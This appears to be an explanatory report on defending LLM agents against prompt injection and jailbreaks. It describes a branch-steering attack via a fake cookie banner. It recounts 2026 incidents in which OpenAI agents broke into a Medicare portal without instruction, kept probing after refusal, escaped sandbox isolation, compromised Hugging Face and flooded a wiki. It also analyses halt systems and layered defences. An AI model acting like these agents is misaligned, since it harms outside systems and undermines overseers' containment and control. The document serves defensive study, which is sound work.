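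Chrome's first version was simpler than this design and tracked only the origins on which the agent could act. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks. In a later description of Chrome's auto browse feature, Google Cloud presents the critic and the origin limits as two of the main protections, and says the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly".

Google doesn't give the critic's miss rate or false alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how often it is right. Hiding the page from the critic probably has a drawback, as hiding tool results did for Claude Code's classifier. A description such as "click Continue" may not reveal what the button does. Google tests the protections with automatically generated malicious sites and pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches.

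### Can a general-purpose agent work this way?

Many useful tasks are hard to plan in advance. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a failing test doesn't know which file is wrong, and the agent can't identify it until it reads the error. Supporters of these designs accept that the designs restrict what agents can do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere who describe patterns that deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks".

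*Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives evidence that the restriction can be severe. It tested CaMeL on seven agents, four of them from AgentDojo. On the other three, which handled GitHub, shopping and daily life, CaMeL completed no tasks because its planning model couldn't work out the whole data flow beforehand.

One response is to write longer plans. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planning model writes branches for situations the agent may meet, such as a cookie banner or a page that fails to load. During the task, other models look at the screen and report which situation applies. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

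The researchers tried this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the restriction. The confined agent solved 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts. The 57% overstates how well the agent would do in practice, since a real user would have to recognise which attempt had worked, and a failed one might already have changed something. Even so, the result shows that a fixed plan can handle more than one might expect. Success depended mainly on the planning model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues likewise found that stronger models lost less performance under the restrictions they tested, so the loss will probably shrink as models improve.

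More branches also give an attacker more to exploit. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack they call branch steering, in which they put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The plan already contained a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the fake one and went to the attacker's site. Every step was part of the plan, so the attack worked without violating control-flow integrity. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because a click on a given spot on the screen has no fixed meaning. Checks by additional models didn't reliably stop the attacks.

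Another response is to let the agent plan as it goes but control where data can go. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the agent writes a piece of code in Scala 3, sees the result and then writes the next piece. Scala 3 is a programming language whose compiler can work out which data and tools a piece of code could reach. The compiler rejects any code that would send secret data to the wrong place, so the code never runs.

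For example, an agent can have a trusted local model summarise a confidential contract. The user sees the summary, but the agent sees only asterisks in its place. According to Garby and colleagues, only one of 1,926 trials on AgentDojo counted as a successful attack, and that was because of how the benchmark detects success. The agent can adapt to anything it is allowed to see, so this approach suits open-ended work much better than a fixed plan does. But the agent can't read the contract to choose its next step, and some jobs require that.

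A company can also divide the work between agents. The sales manager's assistant could handle her mail with a fixed program and strict policies, while a separate agent with no access to her mail or files does her open-ended web research.

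## Harm without an attacker: OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

Giving web research to a separate agent protects the sales manager's mail, but it doesn't protect the websites the agent visits. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Nobody had told it to, and the published timeline includes no attacker or planted text, so an input check would have had nothing to detect.

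### The Medicare breach

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models tried to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and failed. It then got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

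According to OpenAI's later email to Services Australia, the agent had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or passwords, deleted data or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that officials did not believe "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

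The known damage was therefore small, but the public evidence is limited. Services Australia confirmed that the flaw existed, but this doesn't confirm that the agent did little with it. The published extracts from OpenAI's email also don't include how many files the agent read or how long it had access.

### Which protections could have helped

A list of approved websites might not have stopped the agent, because a Medicare statistics portal is a sensible source for research on medical spending. The problem was that the agent kept looking for a way in after being refused access, like the coding agent that searched for other credentials after a login error.

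A runtime check on the agent's actions might have detected an attempt to run instructions on somebody else's server. Giving the agent saved copies of public web pages would have been a firmer limit. The agent could have used them to answer many questions about medical spending, and there would have been no government server behind them to break into. However, it would have missed anything newer than the copies.

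A second incident shows a different weakness of input checks. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that this happened during internal tests of hacking ability, for which the company had reduced the models' safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's.

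An input filter might have flagged these tests because they involved hacking, but OpenAI wanted the models to attempt the hacking, so blocking the requests would have prevented the tests. OpenAI needed isolation to keep the hacking inside the test, and that isolation failed.

Both incidents involved internal models with weaker safeguards than a released product, so they are poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same. But they do show that a task with no malicious purpose can lead to a serious break-in.

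### Eighty-three days before the first warning

OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after recording it.

The email went to an address for security tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not learn of the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

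These delays mattered even though the agent had finished its work, because someone else could have found the same flaw and used it. A prompt report lets the victim repair the flaw, search its own records and change any exposed passwords, though it can't undo the break-in. Incident reporting therefore limits the effect of a model's misbehavior, and it takes little effort.

Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). He raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and described the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The incident strengthened the case for an Australian AI safety law, which the government may introduce in 2027.

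OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models' access was unauthorised and that it should have responded better. The company also set up a local taskforce on AI cyber risk, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

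OpenAI had already faced criticism over another undisclosed incident. Outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by its agents on a German software wiki that had been almost unused for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not made the episode public. OpenAI also promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. The researchers could reconstruct the posts because the wiki kept a public edit history. Most companies' systems have no such record, so their owners depend much more on the developer to tell them about an incident.

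The Medicare case suggests that the developer should report an incident to a named security officer, by telephone if necessary, and ask for an acknowledgement. It should send the time of the incident, the affected system and a record of the agent's actions as soon as it has them. It can investigate the remaining questions afterwards.

### The September incident and the pause

On 20 September, ten days after the email to Services Australia, an agent in training reached the public internet from a sandbox and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timings from OpenAI's incident report. The monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through, and an employee acknowledged the alert within three more minutes. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff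 ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

The monitoring worked fairly well, but the stop failed. A company that had tested only its detector could easily have thought it was protected. This time, OpenAI disclosed the incident within a week.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), it would resume only after validating its repairs and doing more adversarial testing. It abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run with more alignment work. Such a pause prevents further incidents whatever their cause, but it also stops all useful work, so it suits serious failures better than everyday faults.

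### Containment in training and protection in use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the company's protections into three stages. OpenAI contains models during research, monitors them closely when its staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment after public release.

The stages differ because the models and their tasks differ. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model in development may not have completed its safety training. Researchers may also give it dangerous tasks on purpose, as in the hacking tests. It therefore needs tight containment, and any inconvenience affects few people. Customers, however, often buy an agent so that it can use the internet, and strangers can write some of what it reads.

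The table shows what OpenAI's main restrictions do, and whether the same measure would protect a product from a malicious prompt.

| Restriction | Main effect | Use against a malicious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet during frontier training | Prevents contact with outside systems | Strong for tasks that can be done offline, because stolen data has no way out |
| Continual testing of the containment | Detects gaps so that engineers can close them | Useful if the tests cover the product's own sandbox and permissions |
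| Central halt within 35 seconds | Shortens the effects | Useful once something has detected the attack, but too late for a single quick action |
| Review before each wider release | Prevents an unsafe model from reaching more people and systems | Partial, since reviewers can test known attacks but not future ones |

Cutting off the internet is the strongest of the four because it doesn't require anyone to recognise a harmful action. It would have kept the Medicare agent away from the portal. But the September sandbox was also supposed to restrict the agent's network access, and it had a gap. OpenAI therefore has its strongest models look for gaps in the new containment, and it needs to repeat these tests because a more capable model may find gaps that today's models miss.

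OpenAI has also added an automatic stop in case the containment fails. Stopping the training job is the step that failed on 20 September. The software now ends the job if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Offline training does little to prevent harm once a product is online. It might also leave a model with less practice on real websites, so the later stages of release matter more. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before public release. Each stage exposes the model to more people and systems, so a fault that reviewers find early can do less harm.

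The value of a review depends on the evidence behind it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

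### How the central halt works

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system for halting jobs, also called Control Room, which tracks all jobs in which research models produce output, including training, evaluation and data processing. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If the monitor finds a problem, it can alert staff or, when the risk is high enough, trigger a stop itself by sending the job's identifier to Control Room.

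An agent must request more model output each time it decides what to do next. The software that produces this output checks whether the job still has permission to run, and refuses the request if Control Room has stopped the job. The software briefly stores earlier permissions to save work, so a stop order may not take full effect for up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to make the stop immediate.

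If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again. This is sensible for research, where an outage mostly wastes time and money. It would be harder to accept in a product that a hospital relied on, and the hospital would need a safe way to work without the model.

Control Room covers OpenAI's frontier research, and the company is extending it to other research jobs. Public services have separate shutdown arrangements, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to a customer's agent. The customer also needs its own way to stop the agent, because a program the agent has already started on the customer's server may keep running after the provider cuts off the model's output.

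Some American politicians want to make such switches compulsory. Stan describes a bill that would let the Homeland Security secretary order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down, and a rival bill that would leave the switch with the companies. In California, an executive order from Governor Gavin Newsom calls for work on a regularly tested kill switch for the most advanced models. After the September failure, the tests look like the most important part of the order. Experts also warn that large models run in many data centres, some of which the developer may not control, so a single switch might not reach them all.

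### Actions before a halt, and actions that can be undone

The number of actions an agent completes before it stops depends on the whole delay:

actions = rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt).

The following example uses the detection time from 20 September and an invented rate of 30 actions a minute. The faster detector in the last row is also invented.

| Response | Time until the agent stops | Actions completed |
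|---|---|---|
| Staff stop it by hand, as on 20 September | About 162 minutes | About 4,860 |
| Staff acknowledge the alert and order a central halt at once | 15 minutes 35 seconds | About 470 |
| The monitor orders the halt itself | 12 minutes 35 seconds | About 380 |
| The monitor detects the problem in one minute and orders the halt | 1 minute 35 seconds | About 50 |

A reliable halt makes the largest difference. Once the halt is reliable, most of the remaining delay comes from detection. Cutting detection from 12 minutes to one would prevent 330 actions, while making the halt instant would prevent only about 18.

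The kind of action matters as much as the number. Suppose a company's agent starts damaging the customer records it is tidying. Before it is halted, it makes 340 wrong changes, reads 30 private files and sends ten emails to customers. Engineers can reverse the 340 changes if the database logs every change and the agent couldn't edit the log. Restoring the database from a backup would be cruder, because it would also erase any orders placed since the backup.

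Nobody can undo the agent's reading of the private files, though this may do little harm if the contents went no further. The company can't reliably recall the emails, so those ten actions may do more lasting damage than the 340 changes.

Holding outgoing emails in a queue would give staff time to cancel them. For staff to cancel every one, the hold has to last longer than the total delay before the agent stops. That delay is 15 minutes 35 seconds in the second row of the table, so a 20-minute hold would be enough. The halt must also freeze the queue, or the emails will go out after the agent has stopped. Customers would wait longer for legitimate replies, so the company might hold only bulk messages and those with attachments.

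OpenAI's incidents include both kinds of action. Services Australia could delete the test file on its server, but the agent had already read the internal files. In another case that TechSpot reports, a model published a researcher's GitHub token, a secret code that gives access to an account on a code-hosting site. The owner can cancel the token, which makes every copy useless, but that doesn't reverse anything a stranger has already done with the account.

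## How much each added layer buys: an experiment and the arithmetic

Cancelling a stolen token or freezing an email queue limits the damage after an attack has worked. The checks around the model largely determine how many attacks get that far. Security guides recommend using several, but according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "nobody says what a layer is worth". An experiment from November 2026 provides some figures.

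### Four defences and ten attempts

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, tried jailbreaks on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They took 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and compared four configurations:

- No defence beyond a plain system prompt.
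- A self-reminder, which adds a note after the user's message telling the model to decline harmful requests.
- Spotlighting, in its delimiting version, applied to the user's whole message.
- A layered defence, which applies spotlighting and a reminder to every request and then has the same model reread its answer in a new context. If the model judges the answer harmful, the user gets a refusal instead.

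The researchers first tried one fixed prompt for each request. Then they had another language model attack by writing a prompt, reading the reply and revising its approach, with up to ten attempts per request. To measure false refusals, they used 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from the XSTest test set.

| Configuration | Qwen, one attempt | Qwen, up to ten | Qwen, false refusals | Llama, one attempt | Llama, up to ten | Llama, false refusals |
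|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The layered defence did best on both models, but on Qwen the attacker still got harmful answers to 45% of the requests within ten attempts. On Llama, the self-reminder did nearly as well, and the difference could be due to chance. A company that tested only one attempt might have chosen the wrong defence for Llama, because spotlighting looked about as good as the self-reminder after one attempt but had failed on almost twice as many requests after ten.

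Checking the answer helped more than adding a second input measure. With one attempt on Qwen, spotlighting alone let through 20.3% of attacks, and adding a reminder reduced this to 18.3%. Adding the answer check reduced it to 9.7%. Both input measures rely on the model to follow an instruction while it reads the attacker's text, whereas the answer check runs in a context without that text.

The answer check also caused only 16 of the 49 false refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Combining it with just one input measure might therefore protect nearly as well with fewer false refusals, though the researchers didn't test this. XSTest's prompts are unusually likely to cause false refusals, so ordinary users would see far fewer.

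Both models are small, so these rates are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed against the newest commercial models. The differences between the defences are more useful.

### A gate that switched off the other layers

An earlier version of the layered defence applied its protections only to requests that a classifier flagged, so as to spare harmless ones. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and the model received them with no protection. Those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks, so a harmful request that the classifier cleared was about four times as likely to succeed as one that it flagged.

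Stronger defences behind the gate couldn't have solved this, because the requests it cleared skipped them. If those requests were about as likely to succeed as the rest, 34% of them would succeed on an undefended Qwen. Those successes would amount to 13% of all 300 requests, even if the other layers stopped everything they received. The revised design, which applies imperfect layers to every request, let through 9.7%.

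Auto mode's exemption for project files creates a similar gap, since a harmful edit can avoid the classifier. A check that uses little compute can still determine when to run one that uses more, as Anthropic's probe does, if the first check's threshold is low.

### When miss rates multiply

Suppose a service has three layers, any of which can block a request, and each misses 20% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

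0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Independence here means that an attack that has beaten one layer is no more likely than any other to beat the next. Now suppose that 5% of attacks beat all three layers, perhaps because they use a language that none of the layers handles well. Each layer still misses 20% overall, so it must miss about 15.8% of the other attacks. The total is then

5% + 95% × 0.158³ ≈ 5.4%.

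This is almost seven times as many successful attacks. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the difference, because each would miss 20% of attacks in both cases. Improving the layers against the other attacks would hardly help, since the shared weakness accounts for 5 of the 5.4 percentage points.

In the worst case, every attack that gets past one layer also gets past the others, so three layers let through the same 20% as one. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered safeguards, describes independence between layers as "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact".

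There are also cases in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, whose failures have correlation *ρ*:

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)].

If each layer misses 20% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 4% + 16% × *ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.4, 10.4% of attacks get through. The second layer then stops about half of what the first one missed, rather than the four-fifths the company would expect if it assumed the misses were independent.

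### How much real layers overlap

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap on 560 agent actions that a check should block. One check was a set of 174 rules that each looked for a pattern in the action's text. The others were language models that judged the action.

| Pair of checks | Misses of each alone | Expected together if independent | Measured together |
|---|---|---|---|
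| Rules and a Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the model behaved almost like independent layers, while the two models let through nearly five times as many actions as two independent layers would have. Counting a request for human review as a miss, Yang calculates that any two of the main test's four models were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.4 independent layers, and the rules plus one model to about two. Using models from different companies barely helped, since a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek was equivalent to about 1.3.

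This doesn't make a list of rules a strong defence. The rules missed 53% of cloud-computing actions, which they didn't cover well. Adding rules for the cloud cut the overall miss rate by a fifth, but caught no actions that any group of three models would have let through. Yang's test also didn't include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

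Alotaibi and Ahmed studied jailbreaks against seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training. One safeguard, a separate classifier, let through only 3% of attacks by itself, and adding the other six reduced that only to 2%. However, the classifier let through 19% of attacks that used a different method, so it wasn't safe as the only defence.

Without that classifier, the remaining six safeguards let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. The researchers would have predicted 47% from separate tests of each safeguard. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

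### Why layers fail together

A common base model is one cause of shared misses. Two checks that use the same model are likely to misread the same slang or fail in the same language. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave the same wrong answers more often when they shared a developer or an architecture, or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so upgrading two checks may reduce their misses but make the remaining ones overlap more. In Bayoumi and colleagues' design, the model checks its own answers. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that models used as judges tend to prefer text they wrote themselves.

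Shared training data has a similar effect. Two classifiers trained on the same collection of attacks will both lack examples of any attack it left out. If they follow the same written policy, they will both allow a harmful topic that the policy omits.

Checks can also fail together because they read the same input. A disguised word in an email may get past every check that reads the email. A check that reads only the model's answer avoids this, but Anthropic had to let its classifier read the question too. A company may therefore have to make its checks less independent of each other to get a more accurate one.

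Some requests are also harder to defend against. Many different safeguards may miss a vague request for a persuasive lie, yet all of them may stop a direct request for a bomb recipe. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test, how easily a request got an answer from the undefended model explained about 71% of the association between safeguards' failures, and choosing more varied safeguards wouldn't remove that part.

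An attacker can still get past layers with different weaknesses by defeating them one at a time. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that a set of safeguards that had stopped every attack involving highly dangerous requests let through 71% of such attacks when they targeted its layers in turn.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

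1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.8% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that stops 99.2% of attacks would therefore be more likely than not to fail against someone willing to keep trying for an afternoon.

Repeated attempts at the same request are also correlated, which helps the defender. The layered defence on Qwen let through 9.7% of requests at the first attempt. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have succeeded on about 64% of requests. The attacker succeeded on 45%, partly because some requests kept failing however it phrased them.

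Newer models show the same pattern at much lower rates. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. If the attempts had been independent, the rate within 15 would have been about 3%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose from 3.1% to 20.0%, compared with about 38% if the attempts had been independent.

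But correlation doesn't stop the rate from climbing. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface. Without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts got through. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

The attacker in Bayoumi and colleagues' experiment gained mostly from the extra attempts and much less from reading the replies. On a sample of 100 requests, it beat the layered defence on 48 when it could read the replies and 41 when it learned only that it had failed. Making refusals less informative would therefore probably help less than limiting attempts. An attacker may not need new wording either. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that about half of harmful requests eventually got a harmful answer when repeated unchanged.

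A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts behind it. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that success rates rise faster with repeated attempts for some attacks than for others, so the attack that succeeds most often in a single-attempt test may not be the most dangerous. A company should test with as many attempts as its rate limits would allow an attacker to make.

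### False alarms add up

When any layer can block a request, a harmless request has to get past all of them. If each of *n* independent layers has false alarm rate *f*, together they block 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ of harmless requests. For example, three layers with a 1% false alarm rate together block almost 3% of harmless requests.

The next table applies this to the earlier example, a service that receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Each layer here misses 20% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, independently of the others.

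| Layers | Attacks stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked by the newest layer for each extra attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10,000 | 125 |
| 2 | 96 | 19,900 | 620 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 29,700 | 3,100 |

The third layer inconveniences almost as many people as the first but stops only about three more attacks. That may be worthwhile if the attackers want help with a biological weapon, but it wouldn't be worthwhile for a shop trying to stop its chatbot from swearing.

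The total number of false alarms is lower when layers wrongly refuse the same requests, but combining layers can also create new false alarms. Based on separate tests, Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards should together have refused 60% of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, but they refused 83%. Nearly a quarter of the prompts were refused only when the safeguards were combined. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, and these changes can together cause a refusal.

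### Checks that must agree

A company can reduce false alarms by blocking a request only when a second check confirms the first. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this rule "confirmation" and the alternative, where either check can block, "screening". With confirmation, the combined false alarm rate is the product of the two checks' false alarm rates, and the share of attacks caught is the product of the shares that each check catches.

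Two of the layers from the last table would then wrongly block only about 100 of the million requests, down from 10,000 for one layer. But they would stop only 64% of attacks (0.8 × 0.8), down from 80%. Auto mode's second stage similarly led to far fewer false alarms but more misses.

A first check that flags more requests misses fewer attacks. Suppose it misses 2% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless requests, and a more careful check of the flagged requests misses 10% of the attacks it receives and flags 2% of the harmless requests it receives. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 11.8% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless requests. The careful check runs on only about a tenth of the traffic, which saves money. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a similar pair to Anthropic's, with a cheap probe followed by a more expensive language model.

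Overlap has a different effect under confirmation. If both checks miss the same attacks, the pair misses fewer in total. But if both flag the same harmless requests, the second check can't clear them. A second check that always agrees with the first adds nothing. To avoid this, *Agentic Security* (2026) recommends that the second check come from another provider, use different evidence, or be a fixed rule. Yang's results suggest that changing the provider is the weakest of these options.

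Requiring both checks to agree before stopping an action suits actions that are easy to undo, where a missed attack does little lasting harm. For an irreversible action, it is usually safer to let either check stop it.

### Detectors on unfamiliar text

The calculations so far use a fixed miss rate for each layer, but a detector's miss rate depends on where a company uses it. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained detectors on one mixture of harmful and harmless prompts and tested them on others. For each test, they set a fixed limit on false alarms and measured how many attacks the detector caught.

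The table shows their results for DeBERTa, a language model they trained as a classifier, and LLM Guard, an existing security tool they used without further training.

| Test set | DeBERTa, 1% false alarms | DeBERTa, 5% false alarms | LLM Guard, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as DeBERTa's training data | 74% | 94% | 27% |
| New harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 34% | 52% | 21% |
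| Injections and harmless prompts that resemble them | 35% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Larger prompt-injection benchmark | 10% | 29% | 33% |

A company that tested DeBERTa only on familiar data might expect to miss about a quarter of attacks at the 1% budget but actually miss nine in ten. LLM Guard caught more attacks than DeBERTa on the last test but almost none on the third, where harmless prompts contained words such as "ignore". DeBERTa's results are least certain on the third test, where they varied widely with the sample of training data.

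These figures may overstate how well the detectors work, because the researchers used the test answers to find the threshold for each budget. An operator has to set a threshold before the attacks arrive, and the same threshold can give a different false alarm rate on new traffic. On the other hand, DeBERTa had fewer than 700 training examples, and a detector with more varied training data might do better.

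The type of attack can matter even more than the data. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's filters checked for improbable strings of text. It blocked every prompt with the kind of garbled suffix that automated attacks produce, but none of the 100 attacks written in fluent sentences.

The budget should depend on the possible harm. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than earlier models. A company with a less dangerous product can reasonably accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, especially if something else limits the harm.

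### A refund limit and the expected loss

The expected loss from an attack is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the harm it does. For many attempts,

expected loss = attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

The next example, also with invented figures, is a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month to get a $500 refund from it. The agent has the three layers from the earlier example, which let through 0.8% of attempts if they are independent and 5.4% if some attacks beat them all. The company can also set its payment software to limit automatic refunds to $50 per order, and can add a limit of $500 a day on all automatic refunds combined. Honest customers receive about $300 a day in small refunds, so the daily limit rarely affects them.

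| Limit | Layers independent (0.8%) | Some attacks beat all layers (5.4%) | Fraudsters find a trick that always works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 a month | $27,000 | $500,000 |
| $50 per order | $400 | $2,700 | $50,000 |
| $50 per order and $500 a day | $400 | $2,700 | At most $15,000 |

The $50 limit reduces the loss by 90% in every column, whether or not the company has estimated its miss rate correctly. A fourth check would reduce the loss less reliably. If it also missed 20% of attacks, it would cut the loss in the first column to $800. But if the same 5% of attacks got past it too, the loss in the second column would fall only to about $25,300.

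The daily limit makes no difference in the first two columns, but it matters a great deal when every check fails at once. A company that looks only at its average loss might therefore leave the limit out.

The limits also have drawbacks. If 200 honest customers a month are owed more than $50 and each case takes $5 of staff time, the limit costs $1,000, which is less than the $3,600 it saves in the first column. Staff can be fooled too, so some fraud may move to the larger refunds they handle. If fraudsters use up the daily allowance by noon, honest customers will have to wait for their refunds.
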